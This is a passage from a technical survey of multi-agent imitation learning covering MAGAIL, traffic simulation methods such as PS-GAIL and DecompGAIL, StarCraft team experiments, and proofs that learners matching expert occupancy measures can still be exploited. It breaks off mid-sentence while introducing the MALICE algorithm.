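### Recordings from more than one equilibrium

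Suppose half the corridor recordings come from a country where people pass on the left and half from one where they pass on the right, and the recordings aren't labeled by country. The pooled joint table is identical to that of the experts with a shared signal, because the country acts as the signal. Learners trained with separate discriminators can again choose sides independently at random and fail half the time, although nobody in the recordings ever failed.

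In a one-step game, the pooled behaviour is still a correlated equilibrium. The gain from a deviation is linear in the joint strategy, so if no deviation is profitable in either country, none is profitable on average. This argument doesn't apply to a stationary joint policy learned from pooled recordings of a longer game. Such a policy can switch between conventions mid-episode, so someone who deviates under one convention may later face the other.

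Pooling can also destroy information about the rewards. Each country's recordings on their own show that $\theta \ge 0$. But a method that assumes independent policies looks only at each person's own action frequencies, so in the pooled recordings the experts appear to randomize independently, and every $\theta$ fits.

The best remedy is to record the country and treat it as part of the state. If that information is lost and the learners have to act independently, what they learn depends on the divergence. Over joint actions, the reverse KL divergence is 0.69 for learners who always go left and infinite for learners who each toss a private coin, so minimising it selects a single convention. Forward KL gives the opposite ranking, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same for both, as the table above shows. Learners who settle on the left will always get past each other, but they will block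 everyone they meet from the country where people pass on the right.

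## What happens when several learners are trained at once?

Because MAGAIL replaces the expert partners with other learners, every learner's partners change after each update. This makes training harder in several ways.

### Partners that keep changing

In the corridor, a learner that has already copied its expert always steps right. Its expected return is 0.53 while its partner steps right only 10% of the time, and rises to 0.99 once the partner steps right 90% of the time. A value estimate from the earlier encounters is then far too low, even though the learner's policy hasn't changed. This problem is usually called non-stationarity. The single-agent convergence proofs assume fixed transition probabilities, so they don't cover this learner.

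Partners also affect the discriminators' output. Suppose the partner steps right half the time. The two learners then make 1.82 discounted visits to the face-to-face state, compared with 1 for the experts. The first learner's discriminator receives only the state and that learner's action, and its best output for "face to face, step right" is 0.65, which gives a cost of −0.44. With a perfect partner the cost would be −0.69, so the partner's mistakes have raised the learner's cost. This does little harm here, because stepping left would have an even higher cost, but in a large group such interference can hide the effect of a learner's own actions.

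Rewards that depend on everyone's actions also make the policy gradient noisier. Suppose each of $N$ learners tosses a coin to choose between a good action, which adds 1 to a shared reward, and a bad one, which subtracts 1. A learner's gradient estimate is proportional to the shared reward times +1 or −1 for its own choice. This product averages 1, which favours the good action, but the other learners' choices add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N-1}$. With 5 learners this is 2, and with 101 it is 10. The number of episodes needed to average out the noise is proportional to $N-1$.

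Mistakes spread through a group as well. A simulated car that makes an error once in 1,000 steps completes 82% of 200-step episodes without an error. Among 100 such cars, one makes an error about every 10 steps. If a neighbouring car then has to swerve, it too is in a situation that the recordings don't contain.

### How MAGAIL trains its policies

Song and colleagues train the policies with an algorithm called MACK, which gives each learner $i$ a critic $V_i(s, a_{-i})$ that estimates its return from the state and the other learners' current actions. MACK subtracts this estimate from the observed return and uses the difference in the policy gradient. The estimate doesn't depend on the learner's own action, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. In the coin-tossing example, a perfect critic predicts the other learners' contribution, so the subtraction removes all the noise.

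The learners need the critics only during training. Each policy uses its own player's observations, so the learners can act separately afterwards. But the critics don't remove the non-stationarity, because they have no information about how the partners will behave after their next update.

MACK also uses a natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by its effect on the policy's action probabilities, because a small change to some of the network's weights can alter those probabilities a great deal. This involves a matrix that would have 268 million entries for the connections between two layers of 128 units, the size used in the simpler experiments. MACK approximates it with the Kronecker product of two matrices that have about 16,000 entries each. Unlike TRPO, MACK does not limit how far the policy can move in one step. Song and colleagues found that a steadily falling learning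 rate worked about as well as such a limit.

Finally, the policies start from behavioural cloning, which brings the group near the demonstrated states before the agents interact. Orsini and colleagues later found that starting from a cloned policy helped single agents very little. Song and colleagues report no runs without cloning, so their results don't show whether groups benefit more.

### The 2018 experiments

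The first tests used simple agents moving among landmarks on a plane. In cooperative communication, a stationary speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and has to tell a mobile listener. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks. Each demonstration was a 50-step episode with random starting positions. The fourth column gives the earlier baseline, in which clones stand in for the other experts.

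| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL among clones | Decentralised MAGAIL | Centralised MAGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | −21.3 | −20.3 | −18.7 | −15.7 |
| Communication | 200 | −13.3 | −11.1 | −8.1 | −7.1 |
| Communication | 400 | −10.0 | −9.4 | −7.3 | −7.1 |
| Navigation | 100 | −56.8 | −55.0 | −50.0 | −46.7 |
| Navigation | 200 | −43.1 | −39.2 | −25.6 | −23.1 |
| Navigation | 400 | −25.8 | −18.8 | −15.6 | −15.3 |

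The experts scored −6.2 in communication and −13.5 in navigation. Song and colleagues conclude that centralised MAGAIL reached expert level in communication with 200 demonstrations, and that cloning failed to come close even with 400. The claim about cloning is a little strong. Random agents scored −62.5, so cloning with 400 demonstrations covered 93% of the distance from random to expert, compared with 98% for MAGAIL with 200. The saving in demonstrations is clearer in navigation, where MAGAIL with 200 did about as well as cloning with 400.

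The other two tasks were competitive. In predator-prey, three slower predators chase one faster prey. In keep-away, an agent tries to reach a target while an adversary tries to stop it. Song and colleagues had each method control one side against a cloned opponent. The table gives the reward of the prey or of the agent seeking the target. A method does well if this reward is high when it controls that side and low when it controls the other.

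| Method | As prey | As predators | As target-seeker | As adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −93.2 | −93.2 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| GAIL among clones | −90.6 | −93.7 | 26.2 | 24.0 |
| Centralised MAGAIL | −91.4 | −93.8 | 26.6 | 23.3 |
| Decentralised MAGAIL | −85.0 | −95.2 | 28.7 | 23.6 |
| Zero-sum MAGAIL | −89.4 | −95.5 | 27.8 | 23.2 |

Every version of MAGAIL did better than cloning, but not by much. Over 100 episodes, the standard deviations were between 42 and 64 in predator-prey and between 18 and 21 in keep-away. If the episodes were independent, none of the differences from cloning would exceed two standard errors.

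These scores don't measure the Nash gap either, because a cloned opponent doesn't adapt to the learner. In matching pennies, the learner that always shows heads breaks even against a random expert, but an opponent who notices the habit beats it every time. To estimate the Nash gap in predator-prey, one could freeze the learned prey, train new predators against it on the true reward, and compare their return with that of the learned predators. One would then repeat the test with the learned predators frozen and new prey trained against them. If training missed the best response, the estimate would be too low, so this method can reveal exploitability but can't rule it out.

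The last experiment changed the environment after the demonstrations. Several two-legged walkers carry a long plank together. The experts learned on flat ground with heavy weights, while the learners faced bumps and lighter weights. With 10 demonstrations, cloned walkers failed 39.8% of the time and those trained with centralised MAGAIL failed 26.2% of the time. In most failures, the plank fell or bounced off. The MAGAIL walkers had practised in the new environment and the cloned ones had not, so the experiment shows the value of practice more than the value of a discriminator. Matching the experts exactly isn't a sensible goal here, since their movements used too much force for the lighter weights.

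### Simulated traffic

Developers of self-driving cars want simulators with realistic human drivers, because road tests are slow, expensive and dangerous. A simple way to train such a driver is to put one learner on a road where every other car replays its recorded path. But the recorded cars always drive well, so if the learned policy then controls all the cars, each one has to respond to mistakes by other cars that never occurred in training.

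Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, addressed this with parameter-sharing GAIL, or PS-GAIL. All the cars use one policy network and one discriminator, so every car's experience trains the same weights. The cars can still behave differently because each has its own view of the road. The method assumes that all drivers have the same reward function, which depends only on the state and their own action. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this assumption an idealisation, since a driver may want to change lanes only if nobody else is doing so.

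PS-GAIL's training began with few controlled cars and added 10 every 200 rounds, while the rest of the traffic replayed recordings from two Californian highways. Starting with few controlled cars keeps most of the traffic realistic while the policy is still poor. A final phase used 100 controlled cars. In tests with 100 controlled cars, PS-GAIL stayed closer to the recorded trajectories than single-agent GAIL and had fewer collisions, hard brakes and departures from the road. As the number of controlled cars increased, single-agent GAIL's performance deteriorated rapidly, and PS-GAIL's much more slowly.

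The learned driving policy still caused too many accidents, so Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior Using Multi-Agent Reward Augmented Imitation*, added explicit penalties to the learned reward. A car lost 2,000 points for a collision or for leaving the road, and 1,000 for braking harder than 3 m/s². In a second version, the penalties for leaving the road and for braking grew smoothly as the car approached these limits. Both versions reduced the penalised behaviour. Lane changes and the time gaps between cars also became more like those of human drivers, although no penalty referred to them.

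The penalties encode the designers' idea of good driving, and they rule out even the hard braking that real drivers sometimes do. The paper's convergence proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the set of permitted occupancy measures is convex, and the set is not convex when the drivers act independently.

Sharing a policy also blurs the differences between drivers. If the policy's observations don't distinguish cautious drivers from aggressive ones, it learns a mixture of the two. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a related failure called diversity collapse, in which all the agents converge on similar behaviour. A later method, Symphony, counters it by giving the agents distinct goals and using a discriminator to choose among several simulated continuations.

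### Paying for a neighbour's crash

Interference like that between the partners in the corridor is more damaging in traffic. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car that drives perfectly while two cars beside it collide. The discriminator takes all three cars as input, and human recordings contain few collisions, so it gives the car that drove well a poor reward.

A driver with $n$ neighbours takes part in $n$ pairings, while the neighbours have $n(n-1)/2$ pairings among themselves. With 5 neighbours the two counts are 5 and 10, and with 50 they are 50 and 1,225. Most of what the discriminator can detect is then outside the driver's control. In PS-GAIL runs with 5, 10 and all neighbours within 60 metres, rewards became more erratic and simulations less realistic as the number of neighbours grew.

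Guo and colleagues' remedy is to split the discriminator. One part, $D_i$, receives only driver $i$'s movements and the road map. Another, $D_{ij}$, receives only driver $i$ and one neighbour $j$. The reward is

$$r_i = -\log D_i - \sum_j w_{ij} \log D_{ij},$$

with weights $w_{ij}$ that shrink with distance. A crash between two neighbours no longer enters the driver's reward. Each driver also receives a share of nearby drivers' rewards, which discourages it from driving well at their expense. The policy starts from cloning, and a cloning loss stays in place throughout training.

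The split discards some relevant information. If one driver leaves a gap for another and a third driver takes it, each pair of cars may look normal, and the rudeness shows only when all three are considered together.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on Waymo's 2025 benchmark, which has up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians per scene. A model receives one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The main score measures how likely the real speeds, distances and collisions are, given the 32 simulations. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses this score directly as the reward on the same benchmark, with no discriminator. The table shows some of the 2025 leaderboard.

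| Model | Training | Realism | Interaction | Distance from recording (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompGAIL | Cloning, then split discriminator | 0.7864 | 0.8152 | 1.42 |
| SMART-R1 | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 0.7858 | 0.8110 | 1.29 |
| RLFTSim | Cloning, then realism score as reward | 0.7857 | 0.8129 | 1.33 |
| SMART-tiny | Cloning only | 0.7814 | 0.8089 | 1.39 |

DecompGAIL ranked first, but its lead over the next two models is tiny. Comparing it with SMART-tiny, the behavior-cloned model it starts from, is more informative. DecompGAIL's simulations stray further from the recorded paths than SMART-tiny's. Guo and colleagues attribute this to matching distributions instead of individual trajectories.

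In their ablations on 880 validation scenes, the cloned model scored 0.7836 and the full method 0.7889. The full method's score fell to 0.7772 without the part of the discriminator that compares pairs of drivers, to 0.7801 without the part that uses the map, and to 0.7819 with all neighbours weighted equally. All three variants scored below the cloned model, so adversarial training made the model worse when the discriminator was badly designed.

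A discriminator is most useful when nobody can write down a good measure of realism. This benchmark provides such a measure, and optimising that measure directly did almost as well in 2025. *RLFTSim* now reports state-of-the-art realism, and found that the benchmark's score worked better as a reward than distance from the recorded trajectory.

### Teams

Team sports combine cooperation and competition. In *Social Motion Prediction with Cognitive Hierarchies*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2023) recorded 40 minutes of professional basketball drills in which three attackers pass the ball around two defenders. They trained a model to predict all five players' body movements, using cloning and a single discriminator for the whole group. The model first predicts a simple action for each player, then revises each action based on the other players' predicted actions. This resembles the guessing in CoDAIL,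 except that each player responds to a shared set of predictions instead of a private guess.

Recent tests on teams mostly use battles from the video game StarCraft II, where each learner controls one unit. In *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, Seo and Unhelkar (2025) trained teams of five from 50 demonstrations and counted their wins against five computer-controlled enemies.

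| Method | Protoss wins | Terran wins |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 17% | 7% |
| MAGAIL | 27% | 27% |
| Separate IQ-Learn for each agent | 47% | 47% |
| DTIL | 47% | 47% |
| Experts | 55% | 60% |

DTIL, Seo and Unhelkar's own method, assumes that each team member is working on a hidden subtask. It alternates between inferring the experts' subtasks and matching occupancy measures that include those subtasks. Both DTIL and the plain version of IQ-Learn avoid a separate discriminator, and both won far more often than MAGAIL. The plain version did so while treating teammates as part of the environment, so partners whose policies change during training do not necessarily prevent learning in a team of five.

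MAGAIL had mixed results on the smaller two-agent tasks. In a task where the agents move boxes together, it scored −150, the same as cloning, while separate IQ-Learn scored −107 and the experts −99. In a flood-rescue task, it scored 4.5, close to the experts' 4.6, while cloning scored 0.

Another way to deal with partners whose behaviour keeps changing is to train without running them. *MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) learns from a fixed, unlabelled collection of 200 expert and 1,000 poor recordings. A language model compares pairs of recordings, and a second algorithm refines its judgements to pick out the likely expert ones. A discriminator then estimates how much more often each state and joint action appears in the selected recordings than in the whole collection. Both sets of recordings stay the same as the learners improve, so the discriminator's target does too.

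MisoDICE then computes a weight for each recorded joint action, and every learner clones its own part of the action with that weight. Using one weight for the whole team handles credit assignment, at least to the extent that the recordings cover the useful combinations of actions. The weights come from the team's value function, a weighted sum of one value per agent. The sum keeps the optimisation convex, which a multi-layer network would not.

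MisoDICE had the highest average return on 18 of 19 StarCraft maps and tied on the other. In the largest battles, with 20 learners against 23 enemies, its return averaged 8.6 over three factions, compared with 7.2 for cloning and 7.6 for a version that trains each agent separately. The comparison doesn't include MAGAIL, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training with live partners would have done better.

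### The missing opponent

None of these 2025 and 2026 experiments on traffic and StarCraft tested the learners against a best-responding opponent. The StarCraft enemies follow the game's built-in program, which doesn't adjust to the learned team's weaknesses. The traffic benchmark compares simulated drivers with recorded ones, and no road user tries to exploit the simulated drivers.

That omission matters for the simulators' intended use. A self-driving car trained by reinforcement learning among simulated drivers searches for a best response to them. If those drivers brake for anyone who cuts in sharply, the car can learn to cut in, and no score based on ordinary traffic would reveal the problem. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) is an exception to this pattern of testing. It uses a board game and pits the learner against an approximate best response that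 deliberately steers play into unfamiliar positions.

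## Why can a perfect match still be exploited by an opponent?

An opponent looking for weaknesses can lead a learned policy into situations absent from the demonstrations. Even learners that match the experts' occupancy measure exactly may respond badly there, because the measure doesn't constrain how they act in those situations. To describe the problem, we need to know both what the players earn when everyone follows the learned policies and what one player could gain by abandoning them.

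### Three gaps

The value gap is the largest loss that any player suffers when everyone follows the learned joint policy $\pi$ instead of the experts' policy $\pi_E$:

$$\text{ValueGap}(\pi) = \max_i\, \left[V_i(\pi_E) - V_i(\pi)\right]$$

The Nash gap, or exploitability, is the most that any one player can gain by leaving $\pi$ while the others keep to it:

$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) = \max_i \max_{\pi_i'}\, \left[V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\right]$$

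The Nash gap is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium, and its definition doesn't involve the experts. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) adds up the players' gains from deviating instead of taking the largest. With two players, the sum is at most twice the maximum, and the two are equal if only one player can gain by deviating.

The regret gap brings the experts back in. Waugh and colleagues used the idea for one-step games, and Tang and colleagues extended it to Markov games. Let the regret of a joint policy be the greatest incentive to deviate from it:

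$$R(\pi) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i}\, \left[V_i(\phi_i \circ \pi) - V_i(\pi)\right], \qquad \text{RegretGap}(\pi) = R(\pi) - R(\pi_E)$$

The deviations $\phi_i$ are those from the definition of correlated equilibrium, so the regret gap also covers experts whose actions are correlated. If the players act independently, $R(\pi)$ is the Nash gap, and if the experts are in equilibrium, $R(\pi_E)$ is zero. The regret gap and the Nash gap are therefore equal for independent learners copying a Nash equilibrium. They differ when the experts are not in equilibrium. For example, if one expert could gain 2 by deviating, then some learner can still gain 2 by deviating even when the regret gap is zero.

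A Nash gap of zero doesn't guarantee a value gap of zero. In the original corridor, two learners who toss coins are in equilibrium, but their value gap is 0.091 if the experts always step right.

Tang and colleagues prove that the learners' occupancy measure must match the experts' if the regret gap is zero under every reward function and the players may deviate in any way. The proof considers one pair of a state and a joint action at a time, and uses a reward shared by all players that is −1 for that pair and 0 for everything else. Any player can avoid the penalty by choosing a different action in that state, so the best deviation earns 0 and the regret equals the number of visits to the pair. If the learners' regret never exceeds the experts' under any reward of this kind, the learners visit no pair more often than the experts do. Both occupancy measures have the same total, so they must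 be equal.

Closing the regret gap for all rewards therefore implies a perfect match of occupancy measures. The implication does not hold in the other direction.

### What the demonstrations leave open

Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts by adding and subtracting what the experts would have earned:

$$V_i(\phi_i \circ \pi) - V_i(\pi) = \underbrace{V_i(\phi_i \circ \pi) - V_i(\phi_i \circ \pi_E)}_{\text{response to the deviation}} + \underbrace{V_i(\phi_i \circ \pi_E) - V_i(\pi_E)}_{\text{gain against the experts}} + \underbrace{V_i(\pi_E) - V_i(\pi)}_{\text{ordinary value difference}}$$

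An exact match makes the ordinary value difference zero. The gain against the experts depends only on the experts, and it can't be positive if they are in equilibrium. That leaves the response to the deviation, which measures how much better player $i$ does by deviating among the learners than by making the same deviation among the experts.

How much an opponent can gain by deviating depends partly on how the other players respond. If the deviation leads to a state that the experts never visit, the demonstrations contain no information about that state. Recording more demonstrations doesn't help, because the experts still never go there.

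### A guard who never has to act

In a two-player zero-sum game with $\gamma = 0.9$, player 1 chooses at the start whether to stay on the main path or leave it. If player 1 stays, it earns 0.5 at every step, including the first, whatever else either player does. If it leaves, it earns 0 at the first step and moves permanently to another state, $x$. At each step in $x$, player 2 chooses whether to guard, and player 1 earns 0 if player 2 guards and 1 otherwise.

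The expert in player 2's position would guard in $x$, and the expert in player 1's position stays on the path. The learners copy everything they have seen, but player 2's learner has never seen $x$ and happens not to guard there. Player 1's return is then:

| Player 1's choice | Player 2 is the expert | Player 2 is the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the path | 5 | 5 |
| Leave for $x$ | 0 | 9 |

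Staying earns $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. Leaving earns 0 at the first step and, against the learner, 1 at every later step, for a total of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

The experts are in equilibrium because player 1 would lose 5 by leaving the path, and player 2 can't change anything while player 1 stays on it. Guarding is also player 2's best action in $x$, so the equilibrium doesn't rest on a threat that player 2 would regret carrying out.

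The learners make the same choices as the experts on the path, so their occupancy measures are identical, and neither group visits $x$. The value gap is 0. But player 1 can gain 4 by leaving, and player 2 still has nothing to gain, so the Nash gap is 4. In the decomposition, the response to the deviation contributes $9 - 0 = 9$, the gain against the experts contributes $0 - 5 = -5$, and the ordinary value difference contributes 0.

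For a general discount factor, leaving earns $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and staying earns $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, so the gain is

$$\frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma}.$$

The gain is 4 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 49 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 499 at $\gamma = 0.999$. As the horizon grows, the reward sacrificed at the first step matters less, and the gain approaches half of the largest return possible in the game.

The guard is a deterrent, so when it works, the recordings contain no attacks and no examples of how to respond to one. Similarly, a goalkeeper who covers the near post well may rarely face a shot there, and a learner trained on that goalkeeper's matches would have few examples of the save.

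### Why adversarial training doesn't find the problem

Once the learners match the experts, the discriminator outputs one half on everything that either group does, and training stops. Early in training, player 1's learner might still enter $x$, but this would not teach player 2's learner whether to guard there. The discriminator has no expert data from $x$, so its best output there is 1 for both guarding and not guarding, and both have a cost of $\log 1 = 0$. Since neither action leads out of $x$, all later costs are the same too.

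A learner could guard by chance. The cloning rule in Freihaut and colleagues' analysis chooses uniformly at random in states without data, and an entropy bonus would have a similar effect. If player 2 guards half the time, player 1 gets at most 4.5 in $x$, less than the 5 available on the path, so the learners would be in equilibrium.

Random play no longer deters player 1 from leaving when player 2 has more actions. Suppose player 2 can stand at any of three posts in $x$ and only one of them blocks player 1. If player 2 chooses a post at random, player 1 earns $9 \times 2/3 = 6$ by leaving, a gain of 1. With ten posts, the gain is 3.1.

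No other rule can fix this. The game has ten possible versions, each with a different post as the right one. The recordings are identical in every version, so the learner must use the same policy in each. Any policy chooses at least one of the ten posts no more than a tenth of the time. In the version where that post is the right one, player 1 gains at least 3.1.

Even if the learner knew that the experts are in equilibrium and knew the game's other rewards, it couldn't work out which post to stand at. It could work out that the expert must block player 1 at least 4/9 of the time, because otherwise player 1's expert would have left.

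### The general results

Tang and colleagues gave the first theorem of this kind for Markov games. They constructed a game of $H$ steps in which learners match the experts' occupancy measure exactly but still have a regret gap of $H-2$.

Two players share one reward, and each has three actions. To reach a path with reward 1 per step, player 1 must choose action 2 and player 2 must choose action 1 at the start, and again in the gate state that follows. The experts both choose action 1 at the start, which leads to a path with no reward. They never reach the gate state, but both would choose action 3 there, so player 1 can't reach the rewarding path by deviating alone. The learners match the experts at the start but would both choose action 1 in the gate state. Player 1 can therefore switch to action 2 in both states and collect a total reward of $H-2$.

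The deviation in this game harms nobody, because the reward is shared and player 2 also gains $H-2$. The learners are in a sense better partners than the experts, whose equilibrium is poor. The theorem shows that a perfect match puts no useful limit on the incentive to deviate. Acting on that incentive harms another player only in a game with opposed interests, like the guarding game.

Bergerault and colleagues adapt the construction to discounted games and get a Nash gap of $1/(1-\gamma) - 1$, or 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Their version also gives a reward of 1 in the gate state itself, which would give player 1 an incentive to go there even among the experts. Setting that reward to zero, as Tang and colleagues do, restores the equilibrium and leaves a gap of 8.1, so the conclusion still holds.

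In Tang and colleagues' game, a learner who knows the transition probabilities can avoid being exploited. Freihaut and colleagues point out that action 3 in the gate state always leads back to the path in the recordings, whatever the other player does, so such a learner could choose it and be safe. As we saw earlier, a single agent who knows the transitions can similarly recover from gaps in the data, so one might hope that knowing them solves the problem in games too.

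Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset, there is a zero-sum game in which its Nash gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, counting both players' gains, even if the algorithm knows the transitions. The proof is similar to the argument with the posts and uses a family of games that look the same along the experts' path but differ in which action is safe in one unrecorded state. Each combination of actions there leads to a different new state, none of which appears in the recordings, so the learner can't use the transitions to return to a recorded state. It also doesn't know which of the new states are good. Each player has at least three actions, so it picks an unsafe one at least two thirds of the time when averaged over the family, and some game in the family must be at least as bad as the average.

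The guarding game is a counterexample to the same paper's suggestion that cloning should work well when the best responses to the experts lead only to states that the experts already visit. That condition holds, for instance, when each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's. In the guarding game, leaving for $x$ goes very badly against the experts, so every best response to them stays on the recorded path. But a deviating player faces the learners, and the best response to them is to leave.

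Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) corrected the remark in their next paper, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, where they call such a deviation irrational because the experts would punish it. In their three-state game, player 2 can either move to a state where nobody earns anything or start a contest similar to matching pennies. The contest favours player 1 if player 1 randomises in the right proportions, so player 2's expert avoids it. Player 1's learner therefore never sees the contest and doesn't know the proportions, so player 2 can profit by starting it.

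For any algorithm without access to the experts, there is provably a game of this kind with a Nash gap of at least $(H-1)/60$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the game. This lower bound is only 1.65 for a game of 100 steps, but it grows linearly with the length of the game, and more data does not reduce it.

### When a perfect match is enough

All these examples depend on a state that the experts never visit. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if the experts visit every state with positive probability, learners with the same state-action occupancy measure have a Nash gap of zero. Because every state is visited, an exact match fixes the joint action probabilities in every state. Since the players act independently, these probabilities determine each player's policy. The learners therefore play the experts' equilibrium policies.

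If even a few episodes of the guarding game started in $x$, the recordings would show the expert guarding, and a learner that didn't guard would no longer match. How rare these episodes are makes no difference to an exact match, but it matters a great deal when the match is only approximate.

The demonstrations don't need to cover every state, because the Nash gap involves only one player deviating at a time. The learners only have to agree with the experts in states that a single deviating player could reach while the others follow the experts' policies. Even this weaker condition is hard for ordinary demonstrations to meet, because good players spend most of their time in the situations that good play leads to.

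Learners must match the experts' actions as well as their states. Bergerault and colleagues give an example with two players who share a reward and three states, each equally likely at the start, so every policy visits every state. The experts always choose the same action as each other and earn an average of 2/3 per step. The learners always choose different actions and lose 1 at every step. Both pairs spend a third of their time in each state, so a discriminator given only states can't distinguish them.

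At $\gamma = 0.9$, the experts' return is 6.67 and the learners' is −10. One learner could gain 16.67 by switching to the other learner's action. The value gap is also 16.67, so unvisited states don't cause this failure. It is the multi-player form of the weakness we saw in single-agent methods that match only states.

A learner may also be able to cope with unvisited states by generalizing from similar ones. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* points out that the impossibility proofs rely on an unrecorded state that resembles nothing in the recordings. If the recordings in the guarding game included other places that the expert guards, a neural network that represents $x$ as similar to them might guard it too. This seems a reasonable hope for real tasks, where a driver who has never met a particular junction has met many like it. But the protection would come from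 how the network represents states, because the occupancy measures would be the same whether or not it guarded $x$.

### Why one agent doesn't have this problem

With a single agent, the regret gap equals the value gap. Deviating means using another policy, and the best deviation reaches the optimal return $V^*$ whatever the starting policy. Tang and colleagues write the learner's regret as $V^* - V(\pi)$ and the expert's as $V^* - V(\pi_E)$. The difference is $V(\pi_E) - V(\pi)$, which is zero when the learner matches the expert exactly.

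We can see this in the guarding game by replacing player 2 with a machine that is either on or off. If the machine is off, leaving for $x$ earns 9, and a learner who stays on the path misses a gain of 4. But the expert missed the same gain, so the learner does no worse than the expert. If the machine is on, staying is right for both the learner and the expert. In either case, the return from leaving depends on the environment and not on the learner's policy.

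In a game, each learner is part of the other players' environment. Replacing an expert with a learner can change what the others earn by deviating, even if play stays the same when they don't deviate. Other players can also push a learner into states that its expert never visited.

### When the value gap is the right goal

The value gap is a sufficient measure if the other players won't deviate. If drivers always follow the recommendations of Tang and colleagues' route-planning app, the app only has to make them as well off as its predecessor did, and an exact match achieves this. But if a busy driver will ignore a long route whenever a shorter one looks better, how attractive the app makes the shorter one also matters.

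A fleet of warehouse robots that all run the learned policies is closer to the first case. No robot has its own reward to pursue, so none will deviate to get the gain that the Nash gap measures. The value gap is also a sensible measure for a simulator that only has to reproduce ordinary traffic, but not for one used to train self-driving cars, which can learn to exploit the simulated drivers.

Even in a team with no strategic members, a robot that breaks down in an aisle may put its teammates in a situation that never occurred in the demonstrations, and a small value gap doesn't guarantee that they will respond well. The Nash gap isn't quite the right measure either, since it counts only the deviating player's gain, and a broken robot gains nothing. The relevant quantity is how much its teammates lose. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the Nash gap covers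 both concerns. In other games, a designer who worries about breakdowns would have to measure the teammates' losses separately.

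## When does a small imitation error keep exploitability small?

Suppose that one episode in 1,000 of the guarding game starts in $x$, the state where player 2 has to guard. Learners that match the experts exactly are then safe, but learners that match them approximately may not be. A learner that never guards disagrees completely with its expert in $x$, but $x$ accounts for only 0.1% of the experts' discounted visits. The cloning error $\epsilon_{BC}$ is therefore 0.002, out of a maximum of 2, yet player 1 can gain almost 4 by leaving the path. If only one episode in 10,000 starts in $x$, the error falls to 0.0002, and player 1 can gain just as much.

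The cloning error is averaged over the states the experts visit, but a player who deviates can choose to visit other states. A small error therefore guarantees a small Nash gap only if there is a limit on how far the deviating player's states can differ from the experts', or a reason why deviating wouldn't benefit the player.

### A minimum share for every state

Tang and colleagues assume $\beta$-coverage, meaning that every state makes up at least a share $\beta$ of the experts' visits. They also assume recoverability, which limits how much damage one step can do. When one player deviates and the others follow the experts, a single joint action can change that player's later return by at most a constant $u$, compared with carrying on as before. This limit holds for all players, deviations, states and joint actions. A small $u$ rules out anything like a car crash, whose effects last for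 the rest of the episode. In a game of $H$ steps, $u$ can be of order $H$.

Joint cloning fits a single policy to the experts' joint actions. If its average error in the experts' states is $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{RegretGap}(\pi) \le O\left(\frac{\epsilon u H}{\beta}\right).$$

Under any deviation, a state's share of the visits is at most 1, which is at most $1/\beta$ times its share under the experts. An error that averages $\epsilon$ over the experts' visits therefore averages at most $\epsilon/\beta$ over the deviating player's visits. By the performance difference lemma, each unit of error changes the value by at most $u$ at each of the $H$ steps. This bounds both the response to the deviation and the ordinary value difference. The third part of the earlier decomposition, the gain against the experts, is at most the experts' regret, which is subtracted in the regret gap.

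The factor $1/\beta$ makes this a weak guarantee. The shares sum to 1, so $1/\beta$ is at least the number of states, and Tang and colleagues note that it can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Ignoring constants, if $\beta = 0.001$, $u = 1$ and $H = 100$, the error must be below about 0.00001 to keep the bound below 1.

Joint inverse reinforcement learning, which matches occupancy measures by running the learners in the environment, has the same bound. If the class of rewards is complete, the method's error is the sum of absolute differences between the two occupancy measures. An error of $\epsilon$ implies a cloning error of at most $2\epsilon$, so the argument above applies.

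For a single agent, interaction with the environment can stop errors from compounding, because the learner finds out where its own mistakes lead. Here, coverage already ensures that those mistakes lead only to states that appear in the demonstrations. The remaining danger comes from the deviating player, and interaction doesn't reveal it when all the learners follow their policies. In the guarding game, they then see $x$ in one episode out of 1,000, as the experts do. Failing to guard changes the normalised occupancy measure by only 0.002, so a discriminator has little to detect.

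Tang and colleagues modify their gate game to argue that no better bound is possible. But play passes through the gate at only one of the $H$ steps, so the gate's share of all visits is $2\beta/H$, which is below $\beta$ when $H > 2$. If $\beta$ is instead set to the true coverage, the example gives a gap of order $\epsilon u/\beta$, without the factor $H$.

That factor appears in a variant of the guarding game. At every step, player 1 chooses whether to spend the next step in $x$ or on the path, which now pays 0. Player 1's expert chooses $x$ with probability $\beta$ and loses nothing, because player 2's expert always guards. If player 2's learner fails to guard with probability $\epsilon/\beta$, the average error is $\epsilon$. Player 1 can then gain about $H\epsilon/\beta$ by always choosing $x$, although no single joint action changes a return by more than 2. The bound therefore has the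 right order.

### Reweighting the recordings

MALICE, an algorithm from the same paper, removes $1/\beta$ from the error bound by changing what the learner minimises. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance between the learners' and the experts' action probabilities in state $s$, and let $d$ be the share of visits that each state receives. The loss is

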